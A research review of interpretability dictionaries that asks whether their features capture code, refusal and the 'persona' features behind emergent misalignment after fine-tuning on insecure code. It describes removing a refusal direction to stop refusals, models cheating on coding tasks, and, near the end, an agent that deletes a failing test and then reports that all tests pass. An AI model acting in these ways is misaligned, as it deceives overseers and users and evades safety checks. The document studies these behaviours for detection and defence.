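The labels "chat" and "web text" are a poor guide to how much code a dataset contains, so they can't replace the missing figures. Web pages include programming tutorials and forum threads about error messages, and people often ask chatbots to write and fix programs. A chat dataset could easily contain more code than a general web collection, but it would have mostly short snippets with a lot of explanation, and few of the long files that coding agents work in.

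### The frequency rule

To find out why some concepts get a feature and others don't, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt, took the five features most active on its last token, and had the model describe what each feature responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers also counted how often each concept's name appears in text resembling the dictionary's training data.

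Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept that appeared more than about once in 12 million tokens probably had its own feature.

To apply this to code, let $s$ be the share of code in the dictionary's training data. If a pattern appears at a rate of $p_{\mathrm{code}}$ per token of code and $p_{\mathrm{prose}}$ per token of everything else, its overall rate is

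$$p = s\,p_{\mathrm{code}} + (1-s)\,p_{\mathrm{prose}},$$

and with $N$ live features, the rule predicts that the pattern will probably have its own feature if $p > 1/N$.

Suppose a type of security hole appears once in 2 million tokens of code and never in prose. If code is 5% of the training mix, the security hole appears once in 40 million tokens overall, which is below the threshold of once in 12 million for a dictionary with 12 million live features. If code is 50% of the mix, it appears once in 4 million tokens, which is above the threshold. Its frequency reaches the threshold when code is one sixth of the mix, or about 17%.

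Prose can help if it discusses the same thing as the code. If the security hole also comes up once in 15 million tokens of prose, then even with only 5% code the overall rate is about once in 11 million tokens, just above the threshold. But most of the resulting feature's training examples would be discussions, so it might recognise articles about the hole much better than the hole itself in code.

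The rule sets a higher frequency threshold for smaller dictionaries, and most public dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's largest. The table shows how often a pattern must appear within code to reach the threshold, assuming that it never appears in prose and that the rule holds for dictionaries of every size.

| Live features | Code is 5% of the mix | Code is 50% of the mix |
|---|---|---|
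| 16,384 | Once in 800 tokens | Once in 8,000 tokens |
| 131,072 | Once in 6,600 tokens | Once in 66,000 tokens |
| 1 million | Once in 50,000 tokens | Once in 500,000 tokens |
| 12 million | Once in 600,000 tokens | Once in 6 million tokens |

Eight hundred tokens is very roughly a hundred lines of code. Loops and function definitions appear that often, but SQL injection vulnerabilities don't. By this estimate, a 16,384-feature dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for a particular kind of vulnerability, and more code in the training data would not be enough to change that.

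Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, which says that the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. In a simple model of this connection, a feature lowers the training loss by its frequency times the reduction it provides each time it is active. If that reduction were the same for every feature, a dictionary with room for $N$ features would minimize the loss by representing the $N$ most frequent concepts. By Zipf's law, the rarest of these would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

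Some features reduce reconstruction error more than others. A concept that changes the activation a lot is worth a feature even if it is fairly rare. Shan and colleagues found only a weak signal for vulnerabilities, so a vulnerability might have to be more frequent than the rule suggests to get its own feature.

The rule has other limits. Templeton and colleagues tested it only on concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, and counted each concept by searching for that word. An off-by-one error has no such name, so it is unclear which tokens to count. The 50% line is the middle of a gradual curve, so some concepts below it have features and some above it do not. The human judge also accepted some fairly broad features. A feature described as being about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman, would just barely have counted as a feature for Feynman.

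The most serious limit is that the dictionaries' training data was very similar to the model's own. A rare concept is rare in both, so we can't tell from the results whether a dictionary lacks it because of the dictionary's data or because the model barely learned it. This matters a lot for code because a modern coding model is trained on a huge amount of it, while its dictionary may be trained on little. In that case, the rule could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which dataset is responsible.

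### A refusal feature that web text did not produce

Refusal is a cleaner test, because experimenters can keep the model fixed and change only the dictionary's training data. A chat model's refusal direction is its average activation at the end of harmful requests minus its average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction while the model runs largely stops it from refusing, so a good dictionary should contain the direction.

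In 2024, experimenters trained two dictionaries on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model, using text from The Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M for the other. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training data, with identical settings. They wrapped The Pile's documents in the model's chat format so that both training sets included the special tokens that mark a user's turn. The table shows how much of the variance in the activations each dictionary explained.

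| Training data | Tested on The Pile | Tested on chats |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 81% | 75% |
| Chats | 74% | 81% |

Judging by these figures, the Pile dictionary loses only a little on chats, but it was much worse than the chat dictionary at representing refusal. When the experimenters tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a limited number of features, they needed more than 32 from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

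The chat dictionary's features were also easier to understand. Of the three that contributed most to the refusal direction, two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless requests. The Pile dictionary also had a feature for the end of harmless requests, but its other two were active at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". It seems to represent mentions of harm in general, so the dictionary had apparently merged a narrow concept into a broad one. Removing that feature's direction from the model was less effective at stopping refusals than removing the direction of the chat dictionary's best feature. Removing the chat feature's direction even worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

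The experimenters then trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A base-model dictionary trained on chats represented the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on The Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version. This result is the best evidence that a dictionary's training data can cause a gap, which the frequency rule could not show.

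A dictionary trained mostly on prose might fail on code in a similar way. It could learn a feature for discussion of security from articles and forum posts, but have none for the point at which a model is about to write an exploitable line of code. This is only an analogy, and the refusal result comes from one tiny model with one dictionary per dataset. A dictionary with more than 32,768 features might have found refusal in The Pile too.

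### From base models to chat models

Other experiments look more encouraging. Dictionaries trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version, as measured by how much the model's predictions worsened when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced its activations. The same was true of Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not of the first Gemma 2B, whose chat training had changed its weights by an unusually large amount. These tests excluded tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. The dictionaries failed badly on those tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total.

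*Gemma Scope* reports a similar result for Gemma 2 9B. On replies written by the chat model, the base model's dictionaries did almost as little damage to predictions as dictionaries trained on the chat model, but explained noticeably less variance. The paper's speculative explanation is that chat training mostly changes how strongly old features are active, and adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, measuring the damage to predictions would miss those new features.

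Galichin and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, covering six models from three families at three depths each. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base models' activations over 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Switching the test text from SlimPajama to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Across the comparisons, the loss was between 5% and 10%. The dictionaries trained on chats had only a quarter as much training data, so the true loss from training on SlimPajama instead of chats may be higher.

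The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a model that saw a lot of code in pretraining might lose less when it moves to coding tasks, even with a dictionary trained on general text.

They then found that good average reconstruction did not carry over to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The 64 most relevant features rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51, which captures about a quarter of its squared length, and eight features reached 0.30. Yet the 64-feature version was good enough to control the model. Removing it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

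Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly uses existing features in new ways. Only 5 of the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model. Their conclusion suggests that a dictionary could still be useful after a model has been fine-tuned for coding. But a concept spread over 64 features is much harder to interpret than one with its own feature, and someone searching the dictionary for "refusal" might not find it.

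### Why an average hides a missing feature

Reconstruction scores average over every token in the test data, so a feature that is rarely active barely affects them. Suppose a security feature should be active on one token in 40 million and would account for 20% of the variance there. Leaving it out of the dictionary lowers the overall explained variance by

$$\frac{0.2}{40{,}000{,}000} = 0.000000005.$$

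Koriagin and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.005 as negligible, which is reasonable for their purposes but a million times larger.

An overall score can hide even a general weakness on code. If a dictionary explains 70% of the variance on prose but only 50% on code, and code is 5% of the test data, the overall score is 69%. A separate score for code would show this weakness, but not a missing feature for one kind of vulnerability.

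The test data may not contain the concept. *Gemma Scope* used about 2.1 million tokens for its main evaluations, and a pattern that appears once in 40 million tokens has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample that size. Measuring the effect on the model's predictions has the same problem. It can also miss a concept that is in the data, because a model can represent that a line of code is exploitable without that changing which token it writes next.

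A reconstruction score can show that a dictionary is bad, but a good score is weak evidence that it contains a rare feature, such as one for SQL injection. Someone who needs that feature has to test for it directly.

### Reconstruction of code

*Gemma Scope* measured how much its dictionaries harmed the model's predictions on eight sections of The Pile, including GitHub code. The harm was smallest on computer-generated mathematics exercises and largest on Europarl, with code in between. This is evidence that the dictionaries do not fail completely on code, but it is weak evidence about dictionaries trained mostly on prose, because the Gemma training data may have contained plenty of code.

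Koriagin and colleagues trained otherwise identical dictionaries on web text, mathematical text and Python, using the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each had about 32,000 features, and the team tested each on more text of its own kind. The Python dictionary explained 72% of the variance, the web dictionary 68% and the mathematics dictionary 67%. So code is not inherently hard for dictionaries, and Python activations are, if anything, slightly easier to reconstruct than those for web text, perhaps because code is so repetitive. The team didn't test any dictionary on another's kind of text, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the web dictionary handles Python.

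*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on web text from FineWeb. One published example is a feature that a language model labelled as mathematical expressions, code snippets, formatting symbols or sequential lists. A feature like this might help to reconstruct code, since it probably captures something about text that isn't ordinary prose, but it would be nearly useless for studying sabotage. We can't tell from one example how typical the feature is, and the label may be wrong, but it illustrates how a dictionary could reconstruct code reasonably well with few features specific to code.

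A feature search can also fail when the dictionary does contain the right direction. The encoder selects the active features in a single quick calculation, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that its selection can be worse than the best sparse combination available. An encoder that learned its thresholds mostly on prose might leave a useful direction inactive on code. To check for this, a researcher could skip the encoder and search directly for the few directions that best rebuild each code activation. If the right direction then appears, the encoder missed it, and the dictionary has learned more about code than its feature strengths suggest.

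### How much data a dictionary needs

A dictionary can't learn a feature from data in which the concept never appears. If a concept appears on each token with probability $p$, and the appearances are independent, the chance that it is absent from $U$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

Koriagin and colleagues use this formula to explain the limits of training a dictionary repeatedly on a small stored set of activations, a common way to save disk space. In their tests, this usually worked about as well for overall reconstruction as using new activations throughout. With a training budget of 640 million tokens, a dictionary with about 32,000 features did nearly as well on 40 million distinct activations, each used 16 times, as on 640 million distinct ones. This held for both web text and Python. Larger dictionaries needed more distinct activations, and one with 128,000 features needed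 at least 80 million.

Training a dictionary on a small sample repeated many times is risky for rare code features. A pattern that appears on average once in 40 million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size, and repeating the sample can't add it. If the pattern is present, the dictionary may train on one example 16 times, which makes it hard to learn what different cases have in common. A sample of 4 billion different tokens, the smallest amount that *Gemma Scope* used, would contain about 100 examples. The dictionary might still not learn the feature, because the feature would have to be useful enough to take one of its limited places.

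*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October 2026, tested what happens to individual features when data is scarce. It trained four dictionary designs on three models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million. The number of training steps was the same throughout, so only the amount of data changed. Reconstruction came close to the reference with 25 million tokens and was often good with 5 million.

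The features themselves were much less consistent. The study paired each feature with its best match in the reference dictionary, once by comparing encoder patterns and once by comparing decoder directions. It counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The table shows the percentage of shared features for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active features per batch rather than per token.

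| Training tokens | ReLU dictionary | BatchTopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Looser matches can be misleading. For example, both matching methods paired the feature for mathematical expressions and code snippets in the 500-million-token dictionary with a feature in the 5-million-token dictionary that was labeled as being about cancer and other medical topics.

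The study sometimes chose activations that were as different from each other as possible, instead of sampling them at random. This usually produced features that a language model could describe more accurately, but it made reconstruction worse. A dictionary for finding rare code concepts may therefore need different data from one designed to reconstruct typical text, and a good reconstruction score would not show that enough of that data had been collected.

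### Different seeds, different features

Two dictionaries trained on the same data can still differ, because training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three models, with two datasets. ReLU dictionaries were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

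If one dictionary has no feature for buffer overflows, the cause might be the training data or just the random seed. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 30% chance of learning the feature, independently of the others. A single dictionary would lack it 70% of the time, but ten dictionaries would all lack it only about 3% of the time. Likewise, if a dictionary trained on code has the feature and one trained on prose does not, a single run of each can't show that the code made the difference.

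The refusal experiment is open to this objection because it used only one dictionary trained on each dataset. But chance seems an unlikely explanation, since the gap was large and appeared again in the dictionaries for the base model, and Galichin and colleagues later found that refusal was also spread over many features in a different model.

Dictionaries trained with different seeds could contain the same information about buffer overflows but divide it into different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites work suggesting that the features that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and tend to fall into groups that span roughly the same space in every run. More data might not make the dictionaries agree. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, agreement is guaranteed only if there is a single best set of features and training finds it.

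To show that a code feature is missing because the training data was mostly prose, a researcher would need to train several dictionaries of the same size on each dataset, using different random seeds, and confirm with a probe that the model represents the concept. If every prose dictionary lacked the feature and most of the code dictionaries had it, the seed would no longer be a plausible explanation.

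## Which features drive misalignment after training on insecure code?

The best evidence is for features that represent characters, such as villains and sarcastic speakers, rather than code. These features become more active when researchers fine-tune a model on insecure programs, and steering them changes how often the model gives malicious answers. A large dictionary trained on general text can contain them, so studying this kind of misalignment may not require a dictionary trained on code. But active persona features are an unreliable sign that the model is writing vulnerable code, because one can occur without the other.

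### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw. They adapted the data from Anthropic's sleeper agent research, but included no trigger for the insecure code. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

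Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. In a control, the original researchers kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

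Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that code wasn't essential. They created sets of 6,000 questions in eight other areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not. Insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice did. The team attributes this to differences in how it generated the data, and to the fact that the code-trained model often answered ordinary questions with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

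### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of text like the model's pre-training data. They expected the important representations to form during pre-training, so they used this dictionary unchanged on the chat model, before and after fine-tuning.

They then ran both versions on 44 questions that might provoke misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$, they calculated the rise in its average strength,

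$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}},$$

and averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice. Each feature's number is its rank in this list, so feature 10 had the tenth largest rise.

A rise shows only that a feature changed along with the behaviour. To look for causes, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding the feature's direction at every token with a length 0.4 times that of a typical activation. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, keeping the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten most effective features at those strengths were:

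| Feature | What it is active on |
|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships ("toxic persona") |
| 89 | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction |
| 340 | Sarcastic accounts of what not to do |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration |
| 249 | Understatement in fiction |
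| 269 | Scathing reviews |
| 573 | First-person narrative |

None of the ten features is described as a code feature. The nine features that rose most are missing from the table, so a large rise was a poor predictor of a feature's effect. A later study of four open models also found no correlation between how much a feature rose and its effect.

The toxic persona feature had the largest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguishes these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary instructions (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUROC 0.93). Increasing the feature's activation made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and decreasing it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

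Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthens those that would plausibly give the bad answers. Their evidence is that steering the original model towards the toxic persona made all the incorrect advice easier for it to predict, and nearly all the correct advice harder. Strengthening the persona therefore directly reduces the training loss, and it also strengthens the character's other habits.

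### Could a code feature have made the list?

The method was unlikely to find a code feature. None of the eight categories of test question involves programming, so a feature for SQL injection would probably be inactive on them before and after fine-tuning. Even if a feature's activation rose sharply in the insecure-code model, that rise would have been averaged with the changes in eight models trained on advice. A feature that made GPT-4o write exploitable programs would also have scored zero in the steering test unless it made answers to general questions malicious.

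The table lists no code features. This is therefore good evidence that characters can drive the broad misalignment, but almost no evidence about whether the dictionary contains vulnerability features, or whether fine-tuning strengthens them when the model writes code.

A second ranking used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, so someone who read through the top 100 would have found them without knowing how the models misbehaved. Two of the ten features ranked outside the top 1,000. This ranking also averaged over all nine models, so it could have hidden a feature that mattered only for code.

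### The pattern after insecure code

The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of activity across the ten features and the most distinctive behaviour. Compared with the advice models, it was less misaligned in every category and notably less likely to give factually wrong answers, but more inclined to talk about wanting control or violating people's privacy. Wang and colleagues think a likely reason for the unusual behaviour is that they generated the code data differently, so the pattern may not be characteristic of code.

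The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, whether the training data was code or advice. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose the feature partly for its rise in nine of those models.

In experiments that mixed good and bad data, always with 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was wrong. With 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, whose misalignment score was zero too.

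This makes the feature a promising early warning for developers who can't check all their training data. However, the score it beat measures malicious answers to general questions. In a broader set of tests, the score for code vulnerabilities was the first to rise above its baseline as the share of insecure code grew. A developer might also have noticed the problem early by having the model write some programs and scanning them for security holes.

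### Features that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same dictionary and ranked features by how much their activity fell, numbering them −1, −2 and so on. It then increased the activity of each of the 1,000 that fell most in the misaligned models to see whether this restored good behaviour.

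Feature −1 fell the most, and raising it worked best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. In web text, it is most active on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is also the most active feature in the dictionary. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona feature. Most of the other effective features relate to answering questions or giving advice, and again none is described as a code feature.

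Raising many of these assistant features could realign a misaligned model, but lowering them did little to misalign an aligned one. This suggests that the assistant features protect against misalignment, but their absence is not enough to cause it. Adjusting the toxic and sarcastic features worked in both directions.

### A smaller dictionary and the value of chat

A 2025 replication on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct found features for similar characters, including an evil persona, a fictional villain, a manipulator and a sadist. Removing ten such features from one layer of each model substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Both models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, so the results don't directly concern insecure code.

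They also trained their dictionaries on different data: about 70% web and other pre-training text, 30% chats, and 0.5% misaligned examples, some of them insecure code. They expected misalignment to involve the model's assistant persona, and thought the relevant features would be most common in chats. To test this, they trained three more dictionaries on different mixes for one layer of Llama. The dictionaries trained on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment than those trained on chats. They present this as an initial analysis.

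This seems to conflict with OpenAI's success with pre-training text alone. Size is one possible explanation:

| | OpenAI | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Training activations | 136 billion | 500 million |
| Text | Pre-training text | Mostly pre-training text, with chats |

If every feature is live, the frequency rule from the previous section puts the threshold at about once in 2.1 million tokens for OpenAI's dictionary and once in 131,072 for the replication's. Suppose a villainous adviser appears once in a million tokens of web text and once in 30,000 tokens of chat, where people often try to jailbreak the model. On web text alone, the villain is common enough for OpenAI's dictionary but far too rare for the smaller one. If 30% of the text is chat, the overall rate is

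$$\frac{0.3}{30{,}000} + \frac{0.7}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{93{,}000},$$

which is enough for the smaller dictionary too. The rates are invented, but the calculation suggests that chat data may have been a cheap substitute for a larger dictionary. The number of training tokens seems less important here, since even 500 million tokens of web text would contain about 500 examples of this villain.

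The choice of token may also have favoured the chat dictionaries. The replicators compared the models at the last token before the assistant's reply, which belongs to the chat template and rarely appears in web text, and looked for the features whose directions best matched the change there. A dictionary trained on web text might have the right persona features but lack features specific to the template. OpenAI instead averaged over all the tokens in its test conversations except those in the system message.

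The assistant persona feature is further evidence that scale can make up for missing chat data. It came from a dictionary trained on the base model and its pre-training text, yet it is highly specific to the start of an assistant's reply. But OpenAI's pre-training text may have included some conversations, and nobody has published a comparison of data mixes at that scale. The safest conclusion is that chat data helps small dictionaries learn persona features, while a very large dictionary can learn them with little chat data.

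### Where the characters come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text that might have taught models these personas. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice rather than the original insecure code. They found 25 features that could make the models misaligned without this fine-tuning. One, a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning that model on harmful data.

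They then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by the average activation of 23 of these features. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. The team did not have the models' real training data, so the ranking shows what kind of text activates the features rather than where the models learned them. The result still helps explain why a dictionary can learn such features without much code, since villains are common in ordinary prose.

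The documents did not reliably cause misalignment. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions, misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and the highest rates came with many incoherent answers. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3's rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents. So the subject matters, but so does presenting it as an assistant's answer, or perhaps having a language model write it.

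Two studies that did not use dictionaries found signs that the misalignment persona exists before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that a persona direction separated aligned from misaligned answers in a Qwen2.5 base model, before any chat training, with an AUROC of about 0.89.

Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find four main directions for each of four subjects, including code. The sets for different subjects overlapped by about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. If features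 are also shared across subjects, a persona feature learned from prose could be active when the model reads or writes programs.

### The same code with a different purpose

The security course control is a strong argument that vulnerability features don't fully explain the misalignment. A feature meaning "this code is exploitable" should be active on the vulnerable answers whether the user wants them for a course or doesn't know they are unsafe, so the feature alone can't explain why training on the course examples mostly doesn't misalign the model while training on the others does.

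A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a persona could explain the difference. Suppose the model gives 99.9% weight to behaving like a helpful assistant and 0.1% to behaving like a saboteur. The assistant leaves a security hole in 1% of its programs and the saboteur in 50%. If the model updated these weights by Bayes' rule, one vulnerable program would raise the saboteur's weight to about 5%, and a second would raise it to about 71%. But if the user asks for vulnerable code, both characters provide it, and the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning does not literally follow Bayes' rule, but this is the basic idea of what Nadaf calls the inference account.

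The evidence that models respond to purpose in this way is mixed. Nadaf measured how far the first training step would push the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed harder than the educational version on 69% of the questions, but the average difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. An ordinary chat dataset pushed slightly harder in the same direction than insecure code did. After training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The original control result therefore did not replicate in this smaller model's behaviour.

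Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 functions from real projects in the PrimeVul collection, which contain vulnerabilities that people introduced by accident. The toxic persona feature was not very active afterwards, and misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. This fits the idea that honest mistakes don't suggest a malicious author. But the functions were also written in a different style from GPT-4o's, and none of the other human-written datasets strongly activated the feature either, so the result doesn't show whether the lack of malicious intent made the difference.

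### Insecure code without the persona

If a model can learn to write insecure code without strengthening the persona, a persona feature can't serve as a detector of insecure code. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that the fine-tuning method might determine whether training strengthens the persona. LoRA, a popular method that needs few computing resources, freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. A low-rank correction might not have room for a new coding skill, so amplifying an existing persona would be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

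Cundy tested 18 ranks on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that misalignment was highest around rank 50. But it was only about 2% overall, and most of the effect came from two questions.

Drake and Eberstadt found a clearer difference between LoRA and full training in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After LoRA training on insecure code, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after training all the weights on the same code. LoRA moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full training moved them away from it. As the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, even though the share of insecure programs rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%.

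In the same model family, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still caused about 22% misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also describe OpenAI's GPT-4o experiments as full fine-tuning, and in those experiments even insecure code strengthened the toxic persona. Whether a model needs the persona to learn the task seems to depend on the model, the data and the method together.

### Blocking the persona during training

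Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, separated the two behaviours deliberately. They used an existing dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and selected 20 features that could both cause and repair misalignment in a model trained on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned new models with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(f_i - f_i^{\mathrm{base}}\right)^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(f_i^{\mathrm{base}} - f_i\right)^2\right]$$

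Here $f_i$ is a feature's strength in the new model, and $f_i^{\mathrm{base}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same token. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so it doesn't restrict other changes to the model.

Intervening on the same 20 features also worked in six other areas, including PrimeVul's vulnerable code. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow bad task fell by only 4%. These results are good evidence that features found in models trained on prose advice also matter after training on code. They also mean that someone monitoring only these features could see little change in a model that had learned to write vulnerabilities.

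Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several epochs with the 20 features blocked, even with strong penalties. Restoring the original model's activations at the blocked layer removed the misalignment again, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, but apparently not through those features. A second search of the dictionary found new features that could steer the model, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The dictionary therefore contained at least some of the other features carrying the signal, but the first search had not selected them. Some of the signal may also have been in the reconstruction error.

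Suppressing a persona during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from their persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering of the same size along random directions did not increase it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering. BLOCK-EM penalises features only for moving beyond their original strengths, which may be why it avoids this problem.

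### Does a missing vulnerability feature matter?

A missing vulnerability feature may not matter much to someone checking whether fine-tuning has made a model broadly malicious. The toxic persona feature is more directly connected to that behaviour and works across code and advice. A vulnerability feature might even mislead, since it would also respond to material from a harmless security course.

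Whether a dictionary contains code features matters more for explaining how the data caused the change. In the persona account, the model has to recognise at some level that the code is bad before the code can suggest a bad author. A dictionary without a vulnerability feature might show that the toxic persona became stronger, but not which property of the programs strengthened it. That would make it harder to find the responsible examples in a large dataset, or to predict whether a new one is dangerous.

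Wang and colleagues repaired a model they had trained on insecure code by briefly training it on good data. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The activation of its toxic persona feature had fallen but not returned to its original level, which hinted that a problem remained but not that the problem was in the code it wrote.

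Persona features can also rise without misconduct. They are active on novels, satire and users' jailbreak attempts. In the replication, many of them rose even after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. A raised persona feature is therefore a reason to investigate a model. A reviewer still has to examine the code, or use a detector built for vulnerabilities, to find out whether a particular program is unsafe.

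## Can these features reveal sabotage or misuse by coding agents?

Dictionary features can help explain a suspicious action once someone has found it, but nobody seems to have published a test of how often they reveal sabotage in a coding agent's records. The evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment on models that learned to cheat, a few of Anthropic's investigations of its own models, and results from related tools.

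### What an agent's record contains

A coding agent is a language model that reads a request, then repeatedly runs commands, edits files and reads the results until it has finished the task. Its record contains the request, the model's private reasoning, its tool calls, the shell output, the file changes and a closing message to the user. Researchers usually train dictionaries on web or chat text, little of which resembles these records.

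Much of a coding agent's transcript is text that the model only reads. If an error feature is active on a log file, the model has read about an error, which is routine in debugging. The same feature would be more informative if it were active while the model was writing to the user that everything worked.

The steps that reveal sabotage can also be thousands of tokens apart. An agent might delete a failing test early in a session and report at the end that all tests pass. Either step alone can look harmless, since programmers often delete obsolete tests and the report is literally true. The report misleads by leaving out the deletion, and a feature can reflect that omission only if the model represents it while writing the report.

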